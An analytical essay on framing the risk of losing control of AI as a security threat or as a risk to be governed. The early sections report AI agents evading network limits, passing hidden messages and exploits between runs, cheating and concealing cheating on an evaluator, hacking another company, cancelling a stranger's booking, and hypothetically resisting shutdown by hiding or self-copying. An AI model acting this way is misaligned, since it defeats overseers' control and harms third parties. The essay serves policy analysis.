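# Riskification and securitization as frames for the risk of losing control of AI

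## What losing control of AI means, and why its framing matters

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The idea is about as old as computing. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. Within the decade, fellow mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. ABC News recounted both predictions in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026). The subject came before the UN Security Council in September 2026.

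International relations scholars describe two things that can happen when politicians take up a danger. In securitization, people come to accept it as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. In riskification, they come to treat it as a set of conditions that make harm possible and need long-term governance. Which frame suits the loss of control of AI depends a good deal on what the danger is, and people often mean quite different things by "AI risk".

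### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. The word "goal" need not imply a mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, defines even deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. Misalignment in this sense is common and usually survivable. The report gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and expose them. That output was unintended, but it did not lead to any loss of control.

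Writers disagree about where loss of control starts. Bengio and colleagues define it strictly, as a system operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people can no longer reliably steer a model, change it or switch it off, and the loss need not be permanent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) applies the term more broadly still, noting that a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails is technically a loss of control event. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers have to deal with, although *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, usable definition in either the AI literature or other safety-critical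 industries.

It seems best to treat loss of control as a matter of degree, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) do in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They also point out that losing control of an AI system is separate from losing control of what people care about, such as the food supply, and that writers often assume the first leads to the second without showing how. People could also lose control of things they depend on through disruption alone, with no AI in charge of anything. This discussion concerns the narrower case in which an AI system itself acts in ways that defeat human oversight.

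Misuse differs from loss of control in that people deliberately use AI to do harm, and the system does what they ask. A rival state's deliberate use of AI is also misuse, because the system is under control and the problem is who controls it. Two break-ins illustrate the difference. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, reported that hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. People intended the 2025 attack, but no one has shown that anyone intended the 2026 one.

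The categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free, in which case misuse would cause the loss of control. Competition can also make an accident more likely by rushing developers. Still, the distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Keeping a model away from malicious users, for example, does not stop it from misbehaving when legitimate users run it. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list cyber misuse and loss of control as separate policy areas with separate research needs. Against misuse, they want tougher tests of what AI can do for an attacker and tools that let defenders patch flaws sooner. Against loss of control, they want, among other things, evaluations that still work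 when a model can tell that it is being tested and may hide what it can do.

### How control could slip although nobody wanted it to

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, a man asked his AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to move him up a gym's waitlist. The agent found that the booking system let users cancel each other's reservations, and it used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

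Nobody in this story meant any harm. The man asked for a place without stating the limits that a human assistant would have taken for granted. Researchers call this goal misspecification, which means that the goal people give a system doesn't fully match the one they have in mind. It can also happen during training. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

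A system can go wrong even when the goal looks right, because it may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In another experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had led to the same behaviour, so the researchers could not have known from the agent's scores which of the two it had learned.

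The man at the gym could still switch his agent off, so this was misalignment without loss of control. A much more capable agent might have a task that runs for months and access to a company's servers. Shutting it down would leave the task unfinished. Training has rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and getting round obstacles, and the off switch is now an obstacle, much as the stranger's booking was. Such an agent might conceal what it is doing or copy itself to another machine. An ordinary assignment could therefore lead an agent to resist shutdown, even if nobody had built in a wish to survive or dominate.

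Whether this would happen depends on more than the agent's training. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues name three factors: the system must have sufficient capabilities, it must tend to use them to undermine control, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired that report, also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-expert body established by the UN General Assembly. In the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that all three factors had occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

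Bengio was speaking of the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes what agents did during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July 2026. They got round limits on their network access and passed information between runs that OpenAI wanted isolated from one another. They also cheated an evaluator, attempted to conceal the cheating, and broke into some of the systems of both companies, all without a person telling them what to do at each step. Axios adds that the agents found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to swap exploits and passwords. The blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its creators did not intend. People did stop the activity, so on the strict definition this was not loss of control. The panel argues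 that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

### How seriously experts take it

By late 2026, AI agents could break into a real company's systems without step-by-step human direction. Casper and Mindermann report that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. Researchers find it increasingly plausible that AI could break away and follow its own agenda, according to the Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards.

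Bengio's own statements show how far opinion has moved. In February 2026, the report he chaired stated that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. On 23 September, after the summer's incidents, he called the dangers "real and imminent" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. The two are not fully comparable, because the report pooled the views of many experts and the speech gave only his. Experts also disagree on the odds. Some take human extinction seriously as an outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The UN panel declined to put a probability or a date on severe loss of control.

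*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT survey of 272 experts, suggests that many experts worry at least as much about competition to build AI as about AI pursuing its own goals. Respondents estimated that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is a much lower bar than extinction. The five risks with the most severe expected harms included dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage, but not AI pursuing its own goals. This ranking somewhat understates concern about misalignment, because the survey's definition of dangerous capabilities includes deception and self-proliferation, which are much of what makes a misaligned system hard to control.

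### One sentence, three policies

A frame presents an issue in a way that defines what the problem is, what causes it and what people should do about it. Amodei, a trade unionist and a general could all agree that advanced AI is dangerous, but they would disagree about what the danger is, where it comes from and how to respond.

If the danger is the AI itself, the cause is that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably do what people intend, and the policy is to work out how and hold such systems back until someone has. Bengio asked the Security Council for roughly this policy. He proposed an agreement that no firm or state may build AI capable of large-scale harm, under which developers would also have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. These rules would apply equally to American and Chinese laboratories.

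Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue instead that the danger lies in the way companies build AI. On their reading of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and left the norms weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route and the system did not fail. They think that talk of loss of control shifts blame from the company to the model and helps to advertise the model's powers. They also think that liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without appealing to a contested story about catastrophe.

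Their account of the mechanism closely resembles a textbook description of goal misspecification. The two sides broadly agree on what went wrong in the test. The panel itself said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, and Bengio also wants liability insurance. They disagree about who should be held responsible and whether better corporate conduct would be enough. If companies already know how to build safe agents but skimp on safety, liability law can solve most of the problem. If they don't know how, a court can punish the failure but can't order a fix. The panel's brief also raises the problem of losses too large for a single firm to cover.

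The third possibility is that the danger lies in a rival building advanced AI first. This reverses the policy, because a government will then see speed as a form of safety and want to protect its lead through secrecy and keep advanced chips and know-how from its competitor. A three-month safety test looks like three months lost to the rival. It is reasonable to fear a rival's AI, as the 2025 hacking campaign against about 30 targets shows. But the argument for winning the race assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built. If the system is misaligned, winning only determines whose system escapes control. Bengio described this danger to the Council's members as a threat that none of them would choose and none could contain alone.

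So the frame governments adopt matters a good deal, and they can switch between frames without noticing. In a single speech, Bengio spoke of an "unprecedented threat" and then asked for licences, incident reports and insurance, which are routine in medicine and aviation. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and in the same press release offered aviation's incident reporting as a model.

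The first question is whether securitization or riskification better fits misalignment, where the harm comes from a machine that its own makers built and that may misbehave even if nobody wanted it to. The second is whether the language of risk management keeps attention on the AI. It has the advantage of not requiring an enemy. But it directs attention to the conditions that make harm possible, including competition between states, so a government could start with the hazards of its own systems and end up talking mostly about China's systems.

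## Securitization: how an issue becomes a matter of survival

Scholars of security traditionally studied military threats to states. By the 1980s, many wanted to widen the subject to include poverty, human rights and the environment. The political scientist Ole Wæver thought these reformers still assumed, as traditional scholars had, that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he asked instead what happens when someone in power calls something a security problem. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde expanded the answer into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They are known as the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where the ideas developed.

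### The move and its success

The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use speech to do things as well as to describe them. By saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, a person gets married. Austin's successors call this a speech act. Wæver argues that "security" works the same way. A government that applies the word to a development claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

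Suppose a bomb has gone off in a capital city. The interior minister tells parliament that a terrorist network threatens the nation's survival, and that the police must be able to hold suspects without trial. The minister is the securitizing actor, who declares that something is in mortal danger. The nation is the referent object, the thing the minister says needs protection. The network is the existential threat, a threat to the referent object's survival. Detention without trial is the extraordinary measure, because it breaks rules that bind the government in ordinary times. Parliament is the audience, which can refuse the minister's request.

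The referent object, audience and actor vary from case to case. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a summary of the theory, lists an industry, a religious community, the climate and a single species as possible referent objects, and some scholars add humanity as a whole. The audience may be the public or a few fellow officials. The actor is usually someone who already has influence.

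Securitization goes a step beyond politicization. Many issues never reach government. When one does, it becomes political, and people argue over it, pass laws on it and budget for it. If the minister had asked for more police officers and a new law on explosives, terrorism would have remained a political issue. Instead, the minister claimed that the danger was too grave for the usual rules.

The Copenhagen School calls the minister's speech a securitizing move. It becomes a securitization only if the audience accepts both the threat and the need for exceptional measures. Alarming words are therefore weak evidence of securitization. Yoshua Bengio's warning to the UN Security Council, for instance, was at most a securitizing move.

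Wæver's main example of a securitizing move failing badly is the collapse of communist rule in Central and Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the region's governments had treated challenges to the party as threats to the survival of the state, which gave them a pretext for repression. This worked as long as the ruling circle believed it or acted as if it did. In the final crisis, nobody at the top wanted to be the one to call for order. Wæver compares invoking security to raising a bet, because a leader who presents an issue as a matter of the state's survival and fails to convince the audience loses more than the issue.

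The theory is less clear about whose acceptance counts. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", which gives the public little role. The 1998 version requires the audience's acceptance, but the audience can be very small. Stritzel (2007) found that the school's account of actor, audience and speech act had internal tensions and was often too vague.

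Floyd's *Security and the Environment* proposes a different test, by which a securitization exists when the people responsible change what they do and justify the change by pointing to the declared threat. She applied her revised theory to the Clinton administrations of 1993 to 2000, which presented environmental damage as a danger to the American people. Their actions fell well short of their words, and Floyd concludes that the policy mainly benefited the administration itself. Her test is probably the more usable one, because a change in behaviour is easier to observe than acceptance, but both tests require evidence of what happened after the speech.

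### What "constructed" means

Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out. Governments treat road deaths as a fact of life, but they have gone to war, suspended civil rights and set up mass surveillance in the name of stopping terrorism. The number of deaths evidently doesn't determine what becomes a security issue.

Gideon Futerman, who writes about AI and existential risk, argues that matters of security are constructed, meaning that people make an issue a matter of security by treating it in a certain way. In his toy example, country A builds a coal power plant near its border, and the pollution kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody would expect B to bomb the plant. But if A fired a missile into B and killed five people, B might well bomb the launch site, even though the missile killed half as many people as the plant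 kills every year.

The example proves a little less than that. A missile is evidence that somebody in A wants to harm B and may fire again, whereas the plant's owners only want to sell electricity. B's government could reasonably worry more about the missile for that reason alone, before anyone had made a speech. But the number of deaths can't settle whether the missile threatens the nation's survival. Somebody still has to argue that it does, and others have to agree, though the facts make that argument easier or harder to win.

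The theory does not imply that the danger is unreal. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's later remark that "securityness" is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". A lethal danger may never become a security issue, and a government may declare an emergency over something harmless. In his 1995 essay, Wæver notes that environmental threats are generally unintentional but no less serious for that.

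The Copenhagen School declines to "peek behind this to decide whether it is really a threat", in a passage from its 1998 book that Floyd quotes. She objects that this leaves no room to ask which dangers people ought to securitize, which is a fair complaint from anyone who has to make policy. The theory can describe how a government might come to treat the loss of control of AI as a matter of survival, and what would probably follow. But deciding whether the danger warrants that treatment requires evidence about AI, of the kind that researchers collected after the break-in at Hugging Face.

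### Whether a threat needs an enemy

The formal definition of securitization, from a 1998 book quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, does not require an enemy. Someone need only present an issue as a threat to the survival of a referent object, and in this way win support for emergency measures. An asteroid on course for Earth would qualify as such a threat.

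The modern idea of security grew out of war, in which one state tries to impose its will on another. In his 1995 essay, Wæver thinks the word still has these associations, so calling something a security problem suggests that it is an attack and that the state should defend against it. He collects several warnings against applying the word to the environment. Buzan had observed that pollution is mostly unintended, so it falls outside the contest of wills that security has traditionally been about. The political scientist Daniel Deudney had warned that the idea of the nation is closely tied to war and to thinking in terms of "us" and "them". Wæver adds that people used to looking for threats beyond their borders are likely to overlook their own contribution to environmental damage.

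The language of securitization works well when there is a human enemy, as in the war on terrorism. Jackson (2004), in *The Politics of Threat and Danger*, analysed the official account of that war and found a narrative of catastrophic "super-terrorism" and supreme emergency. Al-Qaeda's leaders openly wanted to kill Americans. A government could spy on them, lock them up or invade the country that sheltered them, and each measure followed easily from the description of the threat.

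During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments ordered people to stay at home for months, which most democracies would have found unthinkable a year earlier. On the formal definition this looks like securitization without an enemy, since the virus had no intentions and nobody could deter it or negotiate with it. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, classify the lockdowns as risk management instead, because the authorities explained them openly and the public regarded them as legitimate. But these features can't distinguish risk management from securitization, because a securitization also needs an audience that accepts it, and a lockdown suspends the normal rules even when the authorities explain it openly.

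E-International Relations' *The Ideological Securitization of COVID-19* observes that the language of security can evoke oppositions between friend and foe. In March 2020, US President Donald Trump began calling the coronavirus "the Chinese virus", which turned a question about hospitals and masks into one about a rival state. Relations with China were already so bad that Trump might have blamed it anyway, so the language of security may not fully explain this shift.

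Wæver describes an attempt to build a security policy without an enemy. After the Cold War, European and American leaders warned of "Balkanization", the break-up of Europe into small, hostile states. President George H. W. Bush presented the NATO alliance as a defence against uncertainty and instability rather than against any particular country. This gave leaders a reason to hold the existing order together after their old adversary had gone. Politicians can evidently securitize a danger that has no will. The risk is that they will fall back on habits formed against deliberate adversaries and start treating someone as an enemy.

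### Gains and costs

Securitizing an issue is attractive because it gives the issue priority. If the state does not survive, its other business hardly matters, so a threat to survival outranks schools and pensions. Wæver quotes Buzan as saying that national security "has an enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". A government that has persuaded its audience that an issue threatens survival can act at once, without the usual procedures, and can find money that no ordinary ministry would get. Some critics of the Copenhagen School want governments to securitize climate change for this reason.

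Securitization speeds up action by skipping steps that had a purpose. Parliamentary debate is slow partly because it gives opponents time to find mistakes. Secrecy that may keep plans from an enemy also keeps them from independent experts. Emergency powers extend the reach of the state, and Wæver sees no easy way to stop the people who hold them from using them for their own ends. Money may also be misdirected. Wæver noticed that after the Cold War, security institutions became more interested in the environment, partly because it kept them relevant and their analysts employed.

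Another problem, which scholars call the security dilemma, arises between states. One country arms itself because it is afraid. Its neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms itself too. Both end up less safe than before, although neither wanted a fight.

It is harder to show that securitization makes policy worse in a particular case. *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* (Lentschig, 2024) tries to do so for climate change, another danger that leaders describe as if there were an enemy, though there is none. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called it "the fight of our lives". Lentschig accepts that such language pushed climate change up the international agenda, but argues that it also made states protective of their own interests and so less willing to cooperate. She blames it for the weakness of the climate agreements.

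Lentschig's argument has a gap. By August 2022, 18 national governments had declared a climate emergency, yet by her own account sufficient emergency measures never followed. Under the 1998 definition, that looks more like a failed securitizing move than a securitization that backfired. Cutting emissions is also expensive, and the benefits go mostly to other countries, which would tempt governments to hold back whatever language they used. The climate case does show that governments can easily adopt the language of emergency without giving the issue the priority that language is supposed to bring.

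### Why Wæver wanted less security

Desecuritization is the reverse process, which moves an issue out of emergency mode and back into ordinary political bargaining. The Copenhagen School's 1998 book calls it "the optimal long-range option". According to Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum*, scholars developed securitization theory for this purpose in late Cold War Europe, where talk of national security was hindering democracy.

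Wæver's preference rests partly on how he defines his terms. Security means having a security problem and some response to it, while insecurity means having the problem and no response. The best position is to have no such problem, in which case nobody talks about security, so a policy of maximizing security aims at the wrong thing.

The rest of the case comes from détente, the easing of tension between East and West in the 1970s and 1980s. Communist governments treated almost any contact with Western society as a threat, and confronting them directly gave them an excuse to crack down. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, and others instead accepted the existing borders and regimes for the time being, so that the regimes would have less to fear and fewer excuses. Wæver describes this as turning "threats into challenges", a phrase he borrows from the political scientist Egbert Jahn, and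 his slogan for the whole approach was "less security, more politics!" He thinks détente softened the Eastern states enough to make the revolutions of 1989 possible, though it did not bring them about by itself.

Wæver and his colleagues did not treat this as an absolute rule. In their 1998 book, they accept that a state facing an implacable aggressor can't avoid securitizing, and Wæver ends his essay by conceding that doing so may sometimes seem necessary. Floyd goes further and judges each case by its consequences. She considers emergency measures morally permissible, even when they suspend ordinary democratic politics, if they protect people at large and not just those in power.

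She also doubts that an issue always moves into normal politics when it leaves the security agenda. Under President George W. Bush (2001 to 2009), the US government stopped treating the environment as a matter of national security, but no open debate followed. The issues that the Clinton administrations had grouped under environmental security almost disappeared from the government's agenda.

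## Riskification: how an issue becomes a danger to be managed

In the Copenhagen School's theory, a government can deal with an issue through normal politics or by declaring an emergency. Many serious dangers fit neither description. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, and aviation authorities respond to that danger with inspections, backup systems and wide safety margins that stay in place for decades. They do this without a declared emergency, and nobody expects parliament to reduce the safety margins each year to pay for schools.

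Some security scholars concluded from cases like this that risk had become the new security. They argued that governments were stretching securitization by making exceptional measures permanent and using them against dangers that were hypothetical or didn't threaten anyone's survival. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, proposed instead that risk politics is a separate process with its own logic. He called it riskification, a word other writers had used about a decade earlier.

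### Direct and constitutive causes

Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a constitutive cause, meaning a condition that makes the harm possible without itself bringing it about.

Suppose someone sets fire to a house, and the fire destroys a street of forty wooden houses. The mayor tells the council that an arsonist threatens the town's survival. The council imposes a curfew, lets the police search homes without a warrant and stops publishing its plans in case the arsonist reads them. Once the police catch him, the council can lift the curfew.

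Suppose the same fire breaks out in another town, where the mayor asks how one match could destroy forty houses. The walls were wooden, the houses stood a metre apart and the street had only one hydrant. This council rewrites the building code to require brick walls between neighbours, smoke alarms and a yearly inspection. The code will help whether a fire is started by an arsonist, a dropped candle or lightning. It has no end date, because there will always be some chance of a fire.

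The first town acts against the direct cause, while the second works on the constitutive causes. Corry, as quoted by Morsut and Engen, describes securitization as a plan "to defend a valued referent object against a threat" and riskification as a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". He calls riskification "second-order" politics because it deals with what lies behind the harm rather than its immediate source.

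Timing distinguishes a threat from a risk better than likelihood does. The arsonist is a threat even though he may never strike again, while the fire that will almost certainly break out sooner or later in a crowded wooden town is a risk. Morsut and Engen describe threat logic as concerned with a clearly defined source of danger that calls for urgent action, and risk logic as concerned with harm that could come from many sources at some uncertain time.

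Riskification also changes who has to act. In Corry's account of securitization, the danger comes from outsiders whom nobody can govern, so the town has to stop the arsonist but can otherwise stay as it is. Riskification leads to "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability", so the referent object itself has to change. The residents of the second town have to pay for the bricks and let the inspector in, and some may reasonably feel that this is unfair because someone else committed the crime.

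Riskification, like securitization, is something people do with an issue, and the facts alone don't settle whether they will do it. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, quotes Corry's definition of it as a "social process of constructing something politically in terms of risks". It differs from risk management, which is the practical work of estimating and reducing dangers. Riskification happens when the council comes to see the fire as a problem of gaps and walls. That gives the council a reason to use a fire engineer, who does risk management by calculating how fast flames cross a one-metre gap.

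The line between the two kinds of cause is not always sharp. A third council might decide that every town has the occasional arsonist and restrict the sale of petrol. It would then be treating arsonists as a standing condition, although each one directly causes the fires he sets. To tell which logic is at work, an analyst therefore has to look at what people propose to do about the danger as well as how they describe it.

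### Where normal politics comes in

Corry also hoped that separating the two processes would clarify what normal politics is. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, asked whether governments had securitized climate adaptation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a three-way comparison from that work to study how American institutions talk about AI. The table below follows their version, with the towns added.

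| | Securitization (threat logic) | Riskification (risk logic) | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | A direct cause that endangers survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | No special account of harm: the issue is one that people can measure and adjust |
| Thing protected | A valued referent object, defended from outside danger | An object that people can govern and make more resilient | Nothing in particular: the issue is one good among several |
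| Action called for | Defend against the threat | Improve governance and build resilience | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| What becomes legitimate | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy, in the name of survival | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromise and trade-offs |
| In the town | A curfew and searches without a warrant | A stricter building code | A new fire engine weighed against a new school roof |

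Securitization is fairly easy to distinguish from riskification and normal politics, because a government that keeps secrets or breaks its own rules usually has to explain why. Riskification and normal politics are harder to tell apart, since both work through ordinary laws and assume that people can govern the issue. They differ mostly in the safety margin. Under normal politics, a council could decide that brick is too expensive and accept a few more house fires in return for cheaper rents. Under riskification, the council accepts that houses must meet a certain standard and doesn't reopen the matter at every budget. But somebody had to decide how thick the walls should be, and surely considered cost in doing so. I expect many real policies to move back and forth between the two.

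Corry's scheme also helps sort the pandemic measures of 2020. Lockdowns were emergency action against a direct cause of harm, so they belong with securitization. Better school ventilation and mask stockpiles belong with riskification, though the same health ministry could pursue both kinds of measures at the same time.

The theory is less developed on who does the riskifying. Securitization has a speaker, an audience and often a recognizable moment when the audience agrees. Morsut and Engen point out that Corry names no equivalent actors, and they assume the actors are those with the power to draw up plans and make precautions legitimate. In practice that could mean a little-known standards committee. Floyd's test for securitization, which is whether behaviour has changed, seems the best one to borrow for riskification. If a new safety margin is in force and officials justify it by pointing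 to the conditions behind a danger, riskification has probably taken place.

Corry applied his framework to climate change, which many scholars believed governments had securitized. Securitization was a poor fit because the emissions come from the ordinary economies of the countries at risk, and the usual remedies are slow programmes to cut emissions and adapt. Oels (2012) found no evidence that governments had used extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures against climate change. Riskification describes what governments did instead. It can also serve as advice. Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues cite Corry for the view that governments should focus on mitigating and governing climate change instead of treating it solely as a direct threat.

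### Whether the two logics come apart in practice

Critics find the two logics hardest to separate in climate politics. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) start from the apparent paradox that politicians describe climate change as a crisis or even an apocalypse, but then adopt piecemeal, technocratic policies of the sort that risk managers favour. They argue that the apocalyptic language makes these policies acceptable. They compare this to the Christian clergy's guidance of its flock, which they think needed images of the end of the world. In their view, everyday risk management depends on securitization at the global level.

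This is plausible in the example of the towns. A council would struggle to make everyone pay for brick walls if no street had ever burned down, and a mayor who talks about the town's survival will probably get the code passed faster. The argument doesn't refute Corry's distinction, since one thing can depend on another only if the two are different. It is a stronger objection to the hope that a government could have risk politics without the alarm, but risk politics doesn't always need alarm. Restaurants follow hygiene rules, and inspectors enforce them, without anyone claiming that survival is at stake.

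Odeyemi (2021), in *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security*, takes up the same criticism, that the logics of risk and threat intersect, and the worry that riskifying climate change may be counterproductive. Odeyemi looked at formal debates in the UN Security Council and found that riskification of climate change had occurred there. The Council is a useful case because it exists to deal with threats to peace, so its members might be expected to speak only of threats. Odeyemi also takes the finding as an indication that climate-related security risks are real, which doesn't follow, because the debates are evidence only of how diplomats describe climate change.

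Threat logic and risk logic are best understood as patterns of reasoning that can appear in the same speech or policy. The distinction still matters, partly because the two can interfere with each other. The first town stopped publishing its plans so that the arsonist couldn't read them, but a building code is useless unless builders can read it. Inspectors also learn most when householders report their own faulty wiring, and householders are less likely to do that while the police are searching homes.

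### One concept or two

Other scholars accept that risk works differently from threat but see no need for a separate concept. Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann compared the climate debates of Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States within a single framework. According to *The securitisation of climate change*, a summary from the Barcelona research institute IBEI, the framework sorts securitizations by what they protect (a territory, individuals or the planet) and by whether they belong to a security or a risk dimension. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise write of "risk-based securitization", though they cite Corry for the idea that an issue can be a security matter without existential threats or exceptional measures.

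Didier Bigo, a scholar of policing, had stretched the concept in another way by proposing that securitization consists of the routine practices of bureaucracies (recounted in Aradau and van Munster, 2007, *Governing terrorism through risk*). On this view, police officers who use statistics and profiles to decide which groups need watching are securitizing those groups, even if no minister ever gives a speech about survival.

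One argument for treating riskification and securitization as a single concept is that both take an issue out of everyday bargaining, often with the same agencies in charge, so a researcher who studies them together is less likely to miss a shift from one to the other. Corry replies that the Copenhagen School's concept of securitization is valuable because it is precise. If it covered smoke alarms as well as detention without trial, we would learn very little about what a government had done from hearing that it had securitized something.

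Much of this dispute is about labels. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells keep the content of Corry's distinction almost unchanged but class risk politics as a kind of securitization. That choice affects the advice people draw from the theory. Wæver's warnings about securitization concern secrecy, emergency powers and the search for enemies. Someone who classes risk politics as securitization will tend to extend those warnings to building codes, where most of them don't apply. The label also makes recommendations harder to follow. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour risk management over the identification of threats, and they also want governments to handle AI through conventional policy without routinely securitizing it. In their terminology, the first recommendation calls for a kind of securitization and the second advises against securitizing routinely. Treating riskification and securitization as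 separate concepts avoids this confusion.

### Why risk politics may not be milder

Managing an issue as a risk may not always be gentler than treating it as an emergency. Five years before Corry, Aradau and van Munster argued that governments were fighting the war on terrorism through risk management, and that this helped to explain some of the war's harshest measures.

In industrial France, an accident at work could set a labourer against a factory owner in a bitter dispute over who was to blame. Compulsory insurance made accidents a normal cost of industry that everyone shared, and the injured received compensation. This kind of risk management tolerates some harm. It works as long as somebody can estimate how often accidents will happen and money can make up for the damage.

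Large terrorist attacks fit both conditions poorly, because nobody can predict when the next one will come and no payment can make up for the loss. Insurers still found ways to cover some of the risk. Governments turned to precaution, an idea from environmental law that goes back to a German principle of foresight from the early 1970s. Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

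The principle has different effects when officials apply it to people. In Aradau and van Munster's account, officials plan for the worst case, which is serious and irreversible damage. Because nobody could repair that damage, they conclude that the only acceptable level of risk is zero. They therefore don't wait for proof of guilt, and suspects have to prove that they are harmless. The British government held terrorism suspects indefinitely in Belmarsh prison on this basis. Aradau and van Munster think it hardly mattered whether the evidence against these detainees was a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels or something more substantial.

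The same reasoning leads to wider surveillance. Profiling picks out groups that seem more dangerous than others, but the official report on the London bombings of July 2005 described the four bombers as "unexceptional", with nothing to mark them out beforehand. If any passenger could be a bomber, the authorities have a reason to watch every passenger. Aradau and van Munster link this to biometric identifiers, identity cards and wider police powers to stop and search. Not knowing who is dangerous becomes a reason to collect more information about more people, although ignorance ordinarily counts against drastic action.

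Some of Aradau and van Munster's evidence fits securitization at least as well. Detention without trial is an exceptional measure against a supposed enemy, and they themselves conclude that exceptional decisions and bureaucratic routine coexisted. The Belmarsh detentions are therefore weak evidence about the effects of risk politics alone. Mass surveillance is better evidence because it needs no identified enemy or declared emergency and has no natural end. The first town could lift its curfew after catching the arsonist, but no arrest would let an airport stop screening its passengers.

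Risk assessment can also produce a continuing supply of dangers to manage. *Riskification and the production of threat* (Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen, 2025) compares parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism programme, with EINSTEIN, a system that the US government used to detect intrusions into its computer networks. Prevent's assessors start with an idea of what a person at risk of turning to terrorism looks like and search for people who match it. EINSTEIN at first compared network traffic with the signatures of known attacks. Later it also flagged departures from the usual pattern in the data, while constantly updating what counted as usual. Some traffic will always be unusual, so such a system will always have something to flag.

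The number of alerts on a government network depends partly on how the designers set up the monitoring system, and officials who take a steady flow of alerts as proof of a growing danger will keep finding reasons to expand the system. Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen go further, concluding that insecurity comes from the particular arrangement of people, politics and technology and has little to do with real or imagined risk. That conclusion is too strong, because hackers cause some of the anomalies and would still be on the network if the agency stopped looking for them.

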